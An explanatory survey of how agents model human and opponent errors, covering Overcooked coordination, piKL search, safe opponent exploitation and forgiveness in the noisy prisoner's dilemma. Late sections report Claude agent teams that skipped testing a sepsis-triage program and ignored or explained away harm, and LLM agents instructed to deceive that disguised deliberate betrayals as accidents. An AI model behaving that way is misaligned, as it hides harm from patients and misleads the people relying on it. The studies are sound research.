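*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of training an agent to work with a human partner in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Some agents trained with copies of themselves, a method called self-play that had produced superhuman Go programs. Others trained with a population of similar agents. A third group trained with a model of human play, a neural network that predicted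 people's next moves. The researchers had recordings of about 16 human games in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train this model and the other half to train a second one, which stood in for a human partner in tests.

The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. Agents that had practised with the human model did much better. In a study with 60 people, these agents outperformed the alternatives in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. In some kitchens, they and their human partners outscored pairs of people.

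Self-play prepares an agent for a partner who makes as few mistakes as the agent does, and the same kinds. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents learned to use only the top one. People use both, so an agent would wait for its partner to deliver soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. Using the bottom pot is a mistake only because the agent has settled on a different habit.

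The advantage was smaller with real people than with the stand-in, probably because people learned to work around the agents' habits. The quality of the human model also mattered. A planning agent did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when it planned with one model and played with another, even though both came from the same kind of recordings. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that such models cover only part of what human players do, so a good score with a stand-in doesn't guarantee a good score with people.

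### Errors that stay the same from day to day

The usual softmax model treats each choice as an independent random draw. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes the longer route to work four days in a row. If the model is already given that the commuter wants to arrive quickly, it still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, because the earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

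Their alternative applies softmax to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(λ × expected total reward of the policy)

Each person draws one policy and keeps it, so their errors are consistent over time but differ from one person to the next. We can then use Bayes' rule to narrow down which policy a given person has.

Suppose there are only two policies, one that takes the short route on 90% of days and one that takes the long route on 90% of days. Suppose softmax gives the first a probability of 90% because it saves time. The chance of the long route on the first day is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The table compares this model with one that makes a fresh softmax choice every day and starts from the same 18%.

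| Days on the long route so far | Fresh choice every day | One policy per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 82% |
| 4 | 18% | 90% |

The choice of model also affects what an agent infers about goals. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the commuter wants speed or the scenery on the long route, and the percentages are reversed for someone who wants scenery. Under the daily model, four days on the long route multiply the odds that the commuter wants scenery by about 430. Under the policy model, they multiply those odds by only 9, because four repetitions of a habit are hardly better evidence than one. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference, but they tested it only on prediction and cooperation.

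A real task has far too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to turn a string of random numbers into a policy. Training rewarded policies for scoring well and for differing from one another. The method required knowing people's goal, but no recordings of them.

In three Overcooked kitchens, ordinary softmax predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The new model, which adapted to each player during a game of about three minutes, did nearly as well as a network trained on human games. These scores partly reflect how often players stand still. With those moments excluded, ordinary softmax scored better but still did worse than the other two models.

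Agents that practised with partners drawn from the new model also cooperated better, at least with a simulated human, than agents that practised with softmax partners. Letting the agents remember their partner's earlier moves made little difference. The benefit may therefore have come from practising with many kinds of partner, although Laidlaw and Dragan also suspect that agents with memory are harder to train.

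### Imitation with some planning

A network trained to copy people's moves usually plays worse than the people it copies. It misses some of their planning, and its small errors accumulate until it reaches situations that its training data doesn't cover. Pure planning, by contrast, finds strong moves that no person would make.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combine the two. Their method, piKL, looks for the policy that maximises

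expected payoff − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the imitation policy

(The paper writes λ for what is 1/λ here.) The penalty grows as the policy moves away from human play. With the values of the moves fixed, the solution is

P(move) ∝ imitation probability of the move × exp(λ × value of the move)

If the imitation policy gives every move the same probability, this is ordinary softmax. Otherwise a move needs to be both good and familiar. Here is an example with λ = 2:

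| Move | Value | Imitation | Softmax | piKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0 | 70% | 9% | 45% |
| Better | 0.5 | 29% | 24% | 50% |
| Best, but rarely seen | 1 | 1% | 67% | 5% |

In chess, an imitation network trained on players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and a related form of search raised this to 54.3%. For players rated about 1100, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points, which fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead. The researchers also tested piKL on a version of Diplomacy without messages. Diplomacy is a seven-player game of shifting alliances. At λ = 10, piKL predicted people's moves as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. Search without the penalty scored well but predicted people's moves badly.

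Human players also differ in skill. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) models this by varying the strength of the penalty across simulated players, then trains an agent to respond to the whole range.

*AssistanceZero* describes an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without being told the design, and compares eight models of human players. Two are reinforcement learners that know the goal, three imitate recorded players, and three use piKL. The recordings came from 18 sessions with five people. The table shows four of the models. Prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people did.

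| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, roughly softmax | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The imitation model predicted single moves slightly better than piKL, but it built at half the speed of a real person. The researchers trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with the others. The piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, so choosing a human model by prediction error alone would have led to the wrong choice.

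With a simulated person, the final assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built only 3%. Real participants rated the final assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7, and a human expert's at 4.0.

### Teams of AI agents

A team of identical agents may not avoid these problems, even though every member has the partner that self-play prepares it for. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of language-model agents behaved less ethically than the same models working alone.

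In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the percentage of cases caught was 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

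In the transcripts, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When teams discovered this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Averaged over the models, a single agent's score was 24 points higher than a team's. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

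Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can outweigh the larger number of agents. Suppose an agent working alone tests the finished program 90% of the time. If each of eight coders expects somebody else to test it, and independently does so only 5% of the time, the chance that anyone tests it is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%.

The explanation worked less well on a second task, a news recommender. Teams behaved the same way there, but that behaviour consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so a team's results on one task poorly predict its results on another. The gap may also not be an error, because a program that misses more cases also costs less. The researchers use the single agent's balance between missed cases and cost as the standard.

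Mutual review and a group chat didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification. An error model fitted to an agent working alone can therefore fail when that agent works in a team, because its behaviour depends on what it considers its job.

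### How much to exploit an opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which earns 0 on average against anybody. Now suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 a round

If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, paper loses 1 a round. A policy's exploitability is how far its payoff falls below the game's equilibrium value when the opponent best responds to it. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, so it is better than equilibrium play only if the agent is more than 80% sure that the opponent won't adapt.

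The agent can compromise by playing paper in a randomly chosen fraction q of rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. It then earns 0.25q and has an exploitability of q, so reducing the risk reduces the gain in proportion.

The restricted Nash response gives a better trade-off between exploiting an opponent's predicted mistakes and being exploitable if the prediction is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, calculate it by solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow the agent's model of it with probability p and can otherwise play anything. The agent doesn't know which opponent it faces, so it needs one policy for both. Raising p from 0 to 1 moves that policy from an equilibrium to a best response to the model.

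In the example, the solution for any p between 2/3 and 8/9 is to play paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third, and never scissors:

| Policy | Earns against the rock player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper in a third of rounds, equilibrium in the rest | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The restricted response earns twice as much as the mixture at the same risk. The mixture still plays scissors 22% of the time, which is a bad move against someone who favours rock. The restricted response uses rock instead, which breaks even against this opponent and protects against a switch to scissors.

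The same approach worked in two-player Texas Hold'em poker, where Johanson and colleagues found that their policies were substantially more robust than best responses and still exploited the opponent. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, a set of slides by Johanson, shows that the trade-off in poker is also much better than the straight line that mixing gives. The slides are named after a later method in which p varies from one situation to the next, so the agent relies on its model only where it has seen enough of the opponent's play.

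### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can still lose on average if the opponent adapts. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012; extended in 2015) showed that an agent can exploit an opponent and still guarantee at least the equilibrium value over the whole match if the opponent makes mistakes that lose something even against equilibrium play. Ganzfried and Sandholm call these mistakes gifts.

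Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move earns 0 on average against the equilibrium strategy. An agent that insists on this guarantee can therefore never start exploiting the rock player. But if the opponent can also pass, which gives the agent 0.5 whatever it plays, the agent is 1 ahead after two passes. It can then play paper for a round, because losing to scissors would only bring it back to 0. If the opponent plays rock, the agent wins and has more to risk in the next round.

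The agent must not count a lucky win as a gift. Suppose it plays the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium in the first round, wins by chance, and then risks that point by playing paper. An opponent who expects this plays scissors. The agent wins the first round a third of the time, and each time it does, it loses a point in the second. Equilibrium play breaks even on average, so the agent loses an average of a third of a point over the two rounds. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method therefore credits the agent with what its policy would earn on average against the opponent's move, not with the actual result.

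In large games an agent can rarely calculate an exact equilibrium to fall back on. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023) extends the guarantees to approximate equilibria. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues argue that the traditional standard is too strict for such games, because a policy may be exploitable even if it never tries to exploit anyone. They propose a looser standard, under which adapting to an opponent must not make the agent more exploitable than it would be without adapting. They also warn that opponents may play badly on purpose to mislead the agent's model.

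### Opponents who respond to the agent with errors

The rock player has fixed habits. A softmax opponent reacts to the agent's policy, but imperfectly, so the agent has to consider how its own choice will change the opponent's.

Suppose a patrol can guard one of two sites. An attack does damage of 10 at the large site and 4 at the small one, but none if the patrol is guarding that site. The attacker learns how often the patrol guards each site, then chooses which to attack by softmax with λ = 0.3.

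| How the patrol plans | Time at the large site | Damage, softmax attacker | Damage, perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 71% | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Best response to observed attacks | 93% | 2.86 | 3.73 |
| Anticipates the attacker's response | 82% | 2.70 | 3.28 |

At the equilibrium, the softmax attacker chooses each site half the time. A patrol that responds to these attacks spends more time at the large site, the attacker shifts towards the small one, and the patrol adjusts again. They settle at the outcome in the second row, where the attacker's errors no longer benefit the patrol. The patrol in the third row does better because it predicts how the attacker will respond to each schedule.

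Milec and colleagues call the second row a quantal Nash equilibrium and the third a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. They prove that playing a quantal Nash equilibrium can do even worse than ordinary equilibrium play against a softmax opponent. Finding a quantal Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in one-shot games, roughly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general. Finding a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, even if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every problem of either kind.

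They therefore propose two shortcuts. The first mixes the quantal Nash policy with an ordinary equilibrium policy and searches for the best proportion. In the patrol example, this would find the 82% schedule, which lies between the other two. The second adapts the restricted Nash response. In each round of the calculation, the opponent makes a softmax response with probability p and a best response otherwise.

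Milec and colleagues tested the second shortcut on a version of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, with almost 100 million possible sequences of play. Gain here is how much more a policy earns against the softmax opponent than the game's equilibrium value.

| Policy | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate equilibrium | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Quantal Nash | 2.36 | 4.05 |
| Restricted response to softmax | 2.41 | 3.85 |

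Even the approximate equilibrium gains against the softmax opponent, because Goofspiel, unlike rock-paper-scissors, has moves that lose against equilibrium play. The restricted response doubles that gain but risks much more. If the only alternative to the softmax opponent is a perfect one, the restricted response is the better choice of the two only when the agent is at least 75% sure of the softmax model. Its advantage over the quantal Nash policy is small in this game but was consistent across the researchers' other tests.

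Security agencies have used softmax models of attackers in the field. Milec and colleagues cite several deployments, including PAWS, which plans patrols against poachers. These deployments are evidence that the models are practical, but showing that the softmax assumption prevents more attacks would require a comparison with patrols planned without it. That comparison is difficult because patrols don't see every attack, and the ones they miss may be in the places where the model is wrong.

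### The same wrong model with a partner and an opponent

Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why self-play works better in contests than in joint tasks. In the contest, the agent expects perfect play and chooses a move that should earn it 3, but it gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the joint task, the agent chooses a plan that should earn both of them 8, but they get 1 because the human makes a mistake.

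An agent can also do worse by assuming too many errors. Suppose a joint plan is worth 8 if the partner does their part and 1 if they don't, while working alone is worth 5. One agent assumes that the partner always does their part, and another assumes that they do so 40% of the time. The table compares what each agent gets when its assumption is wrong with what it could have got, and gives the same comparison for rock-paper-scissors.

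| | Assumes no errors, wrongly | Assumes errors, wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | 3.8 instead of 5 | 5 instead of 8 |
| Opponent | 0 instead of 0.25 | −1 instead of 0 |

When an agent knows little about its opponent, it can safely assume the opponent plays perfectly only if the contest has two players and one side's gain is the other's loss. If the opponent then makes mistakes, the agent only misses a possible gain. In a game with more players, such as Diplomacy, one player's blunder can strengthen a second player at the expense of a third who played perfectly. Assuming that a partner plays perfectly can make the agent rely on help that never comes.

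## Telling a mistake from a hostile move in repeated games

An agent that meets the same counterpart many times can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. Before punishing a bad move, it has to judge whether the move was deliberate, because punishing a mistake can start a cycle of retaliation that neither side wanted.

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's points first:

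| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting always earns more than cooperating. Over many rounds, cooperation can be worthwhile because either player can withdraw it later. The best-known rule for deciding when to cooperate is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The noisy version of the game adds a small chance that a player makes the opposite of the move they intended, similar to Selten's trembles.

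### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and Ann defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | cooperates | defects (slip) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Ben | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

Ben punishes the slip in round 3, Ann punishes the punishment in round 4, and so on. Each averages 2.5 points a round until somebody slips again. The next slip either restores cooperation or leaves both of them defecting, and later slips keep moving them between these patterns. In the long run, each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, so the average is

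(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The long-run average is the same however rare slips are, because only another slip can end a feud. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Rare slips do delay the damage. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, a relationship of ten rounds has an 82% chance of ending without a slip.

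In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise made people less cooperative when their partner played tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could offset this.

In an error of action, like Ann's, the player who slipped knows about it. In an error of perception, Ann cooperates but Ben sees a defection. When Ben retaliates, he thinks he is punishing her, but she thinks he has attacked her for no reason. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, which studies conflicts of this kind, points out that neither side will apologise, because each believes the other owes it an apology.

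### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after its partner cooperates, and forgives a defection with probability g. If Ann defects by mistake, Ben forgives her with probability g. If he retaliates instead, Ann forgives him with the same probability. At g = 1/3, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliations on average. With a 1% error rate, two such players average 2.97 points a round.

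Forgiveness also makes defection more attractive. Suppose Ann defects once on purpose and then goes back to cooperating. She gains 2 in the first round, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round Ben punishes her with probability 1 − g, and she gets 0 instead of 3. The defection is unprofitable as long as

3 × (1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3

If she defects in every round, she averages 5g + (1 − g), which exceeds 3 only when g is above 1/2. The general limit on forgiveness is the smaller of these two thresholds. Write T for the lone defector's payoff, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator's payoff. Then

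maximum g = the smaller of 1 − (T − R) / (R − S) and (R − P) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2. The next table shows what an opponent earns per round against different levels of forgiveness, leaving out slips:

| Forgiveness g | Always cooperates | Alternates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3.25 | 3 |
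| 2/3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.67 |

If Ben forgives more than 1/3 of defections, an opponent does better by defecting every other round than by cooperating. The limit is lower if the relationship may end soon, because Ben may never get to retaliate. With a 90% chance of another round after each one, the limit falls to 26%. If that chance is below two in three, no rate of forgiveness is safe.

How often a strategy forgives mutual defection also affects whether its opponents have a reason to cooperate. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes "equalizer" rules, which give every opponent the same long-run average payoff. One of these rules forgives a third of defections against its own cooperation and two-thirds of mutual defections. Its opponents average exactly 3 whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate.

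Generosity below the limit can do well. The philosopher Patrick Grim recounts that generous tit-for-tat, rather than plain tit-for-tat, won in the end when Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations with random errors in 1992. But generous tit-for-tat does badly in a population of defectors, and according to Boerlijst and colleagues it needs another strategy to establish cooperation first.

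### Contrition, and repeating what worked

Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is in the wrong. A player who defects without provocation loses good standing and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing may punish one in bad standing without losing their own good standing. If Ann defects by mistake, Ben defects once while Ann cooperates, and then both cooperate again. Because forgiveness doesn't depend on chance, a constant defector gains nothing after the first round.

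This repair requires the players to agree on who defected first. If Ben wrongly sees Ann defect, he punishes her. Both consider themselves in good standing, so Ann punishes him in return, and they take turns defecting as in tit-for-tat. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations that started with players who always defected, using a payoff of 5.5 for a lone defector. Contrite rules or close relatives took over in 79 of them, but the simulations included only errors of action, not misperceptions like Ben's.

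Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. After Ann's slip, she repeats her defection because it earned her 5, and Ben switches to defection because he got 0. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. The rule repairs errors of perception in much the same way, because it doesn't require the players to agree on who was at fault.

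Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a constant defector. It keeps switching back to cooperation, so it gets 0 and 1 in turn while the defector gets 5 and 1. The defector averages 3, the same as for mutual cooperation. The rule also exploits a partner who always cooperates, because after one accidental defection it gets 5 every round and so keeps defecting.

The table compares the rules when errors are rare. The middle columns show the total points the two players lose after one error when both follow the same rule.

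| Rule | Error of action | Error of perception | Earns against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 a round until the next error | 1 a round until the next error | 1 |
| Generous, g = 1/3 | 3 on average | 2 on average | 0.67 |
| Contrite | 2 | 1 a round until the next error | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The best choice also depends on what the other players do. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective with players who hadn't adapted to noise, while contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation with players who had. An agent that meets strangers or can't be sure what the other side saw therefore has more reason to be generous than contrite.

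### Was it a slip?

None of these rules estimates how likely it is that a defection was accidental. Bayes' rule can. Suppose the other player is either friendly, and plays tit-for-tat, or hostile, and always means to defect. Let h be the prior probability of a hostile player and ε the error rate. If the first move the agent sees is a defection, then

P(slip | defection) = ε × (1 − h) / (ε × (1 − h) + (1 − ε) × h)

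With a 5% error rate and a 10% chance that the other player is hostile, the chance that a first defection was a slip is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. If the agent cooperates anyway and the other player defects again, the chance that both defections were slips is 2.4%.

| Error rate | Prior chance of hostility | Slip, after one defection | Slips, after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 0.1% |
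| 5% | 10% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 12.5% | 10% | 56% | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 5% | 1% | 84% | 22% |
| 12.5% | 1% | 93% | 67% |

The more reliable the other player's moves are, the more a single defection reveals.

A defection that was probably deliberate may still be worth forgiving. Suppose 20 rounds remain. If the other player is friendly, replying with tit-for-tat starts a cycle of retaliation that lowers the agent's total from 60 points to 50. If the other player is hostile, ignoring one defection loses the agent 1 point. Forgiving is therefore better if the chance of a slip is above 1 in 11, or 9%. With a 5% error rate and a 10% prior that the other player is hostile, the chance of a slip is 32% after the first defection and 2.4% after the second, so the agent should forgive the first and punish the second, a rule known as tit-for-two-tats. An agent that could retaliate once and then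 accept the other player's reply without retaliating again would lose only 1 point with a friendly player, so it should forgive only if a slip is more likely than not.

Retaliation also makes later moves harder to interpret. Once the agent has defected, a friendly tit-for-tat player will defect in return, just as a hostile player would.

The calculation depends on including the right kinds of player in the model. Tit-for-two-tats never punishes an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating, so that opponent earns 4 points a round. A subtler opportunist might defect on purpose in one round out of five. With a 5% error rate, this player defects in 23% of rounds and a friendly player in 5%, so one defection multiplies the odds of opportunism by only 4.6. The difference is clear over 100 rounds, when the friendly player would defect about 5 times and the opportunist about 23.

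Systematic errors cause the opposite problem. Suppose that 5% of friendly players misunderstand the task and defect every time, while the others never slip. The chance that a first defection is innocent is still about a third, but a second defection now hardly changes it. An agent that assumes slips are independent would conclude after two defections that the player was almost certainly hostile. Asking the player about the task would be more useful than watching for a third defection.

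### What people do when moves can go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the treatment. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In the four main treatments, each move had a one in eight chance of being reversed. The researchers also tested error rates of one in sixteen and zero with the largest benefit. Each person played under a single error rate and knew what it was. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had.

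When the benefit was 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time and kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 63% to 67% of cases. Once they had started to punish, they returned to cooperation in 18% to 33% of cases.

The researchers estimated how many people used each strategy, and simulated what it would earn per game against that mixture of players:

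| Strategy | Share, benefit 3 | Points | Share, benefit 8 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 3.73 | 23% | 21.04 |
| Defect forever after one defection | 14% | 3.02 | 4% | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.40 | 7% | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5% | 1.53 | 20% | 29.67 |
| Tit-for-three-tats | 1% | 0.90 | 9% | 29.56 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 0.72 | 0% | 25.36 |

With the large benefit, tit-for-two-tats earned more than any other strategy that people used. It beat tit-for-tat by only about 2%, probably because games lasted about eight rounds and left little time for long feuds. Strategies that gave up on a partner after one defection earned much less. With the small benefit, the more forgiving a strategy was, the less it earned.

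Leniency could still be exploited. A player who defected once at the start and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more, at 29.73, but nobody seems to have used this strategy. Players who always defected did badly with the large benefit but remained common. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players rarely tried cooperating, so they never learned that it would earn more.

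Leniency rose and then fell as errors became more common. With the large benefit, people overlooked 42% of first defections when there were no errors, 77% when the error rate was one in sixteen, and 66% when it was one in eight. The drop surprised the researchers, but Bayes' rule may explain it. Constant defectors made up an estimated 5% of players at one in sixteen and 23% at one in eight. On those estimates, the chance that a first-round defection was a slip would be 56% at one in sixteen and 32% at one in eight, so people with a rough sense of how common constant defectors were would have had reason to be less lenient at the higher error rate.

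FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication of the study, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, used the same game but showed players both the move their partner had intended and the move that was carried out. Cooperation rose from 32% to 60% with the small benefit and from 59% to 75% with the large one, about as high as in games without errors. When the two moves differed, players responded to the intended one 82% of the time. They also used simpler strategies, based only on the previous round, which suggests that players in the earlier experiment looked further back to work out what their partner had intended.

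Some players took accidents into account. With the small benefit, an estimated 15% of players used a strategy that counted accidental defections against their partner. With the large benefit, 19% overlooked an intended defection if it accidentally came out as cooperation.

### Language models in noisy games

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, ran the noisy game with copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The software reversed 10% of moves. The agents knew that unintended moves could happen but weren't told how often. Some agents were instructed to be benevolent, some were instructed to deceive, and some had neutral instructions. Each pairing played 15 games of 30 rounds with messages and 15 without.

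Without messages, the neutral agents behaved like harsh versions of tit-for-tat. In one game, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent, the two began retaliating out of step, and from round 20 both defected until the end. Being able to announce a return to cooperation helped, but neutral agents still returned to cooperation only 22% of the time after mutual defection, compared with 9% without messages. Agents given benevolent instructions intended to cooperate in only 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them.

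Messages also let deceptive agents pass off deliberate defections as mistakes. After promising to cooperate, deceptive agents chose to defect 83% of the time, neutral agents 1% and benevolent agents never. When a tenth of moves are reversed, a neutral agent breaks its promise about 11% of the time and a deceptive agent about 76%. One broken promise therefore multiplies the odds that an agent is deceptive rather than neutral by about 7. An observer that starts out trusting should often forgive the first broken promise and become suspicious after a second.

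The researchers also used a classifier that read the deceptive agents' internal activations. It perfectly separated deliberate betrayals from reversed moves, while a classifier that read only the agents' messages did little better than chance. Reading activations resembles the human experiment with visible intentions, but it requires access to the other agent's internals. The sample included only 25 reversed moves, and the researchers took the readings just as the agent declared its choice.

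Forgiveness is riskier in groups, where an agent often can't withhold cooperation from just one member. In a second game, four agents shared a resource that yielded less unless some of them gave up their harvest to clean it. One deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 a round when the agents couldn't send messages and 7.13 when they could, because it claimed to be cleaning while it harvested. The others couldn't exclude it from the benefits of their cleaning.

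Other studies suggest that language models can forgive, depending on the model and the setting. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents chose how much to produce in a shared market, and the experimenters made one of them overproduce in round 6. The other raised its own output in response, then returned to the cooperative level after the first cut back. This was a single demonstration, and the conciliatory move was clear. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that giving agents a longer record of past rounds tended to erode cooperation, but some models, including Llama-3.3-70B, kept cooperating after early defections and treated their own cooperation as a signal that could rebuild trust. A longer record makes it easier to tell an opportunist from a player who slips, but it also keeps every past defection in view.

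An agent can't safely use a prior learned from people when its counterpart is a language model. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) puts human cooperation in prisoner's dilemma studies at between 20% and 50%. Each model it tested either cooperated far more than that or didn't cooperate at all. An isolated defection by a highly cooperative model is more likely to be a mistake than one by a person. If the model is the uncooperative kind, the agent should expect deliberate defection from the start, and any cooperation may be a mistake.
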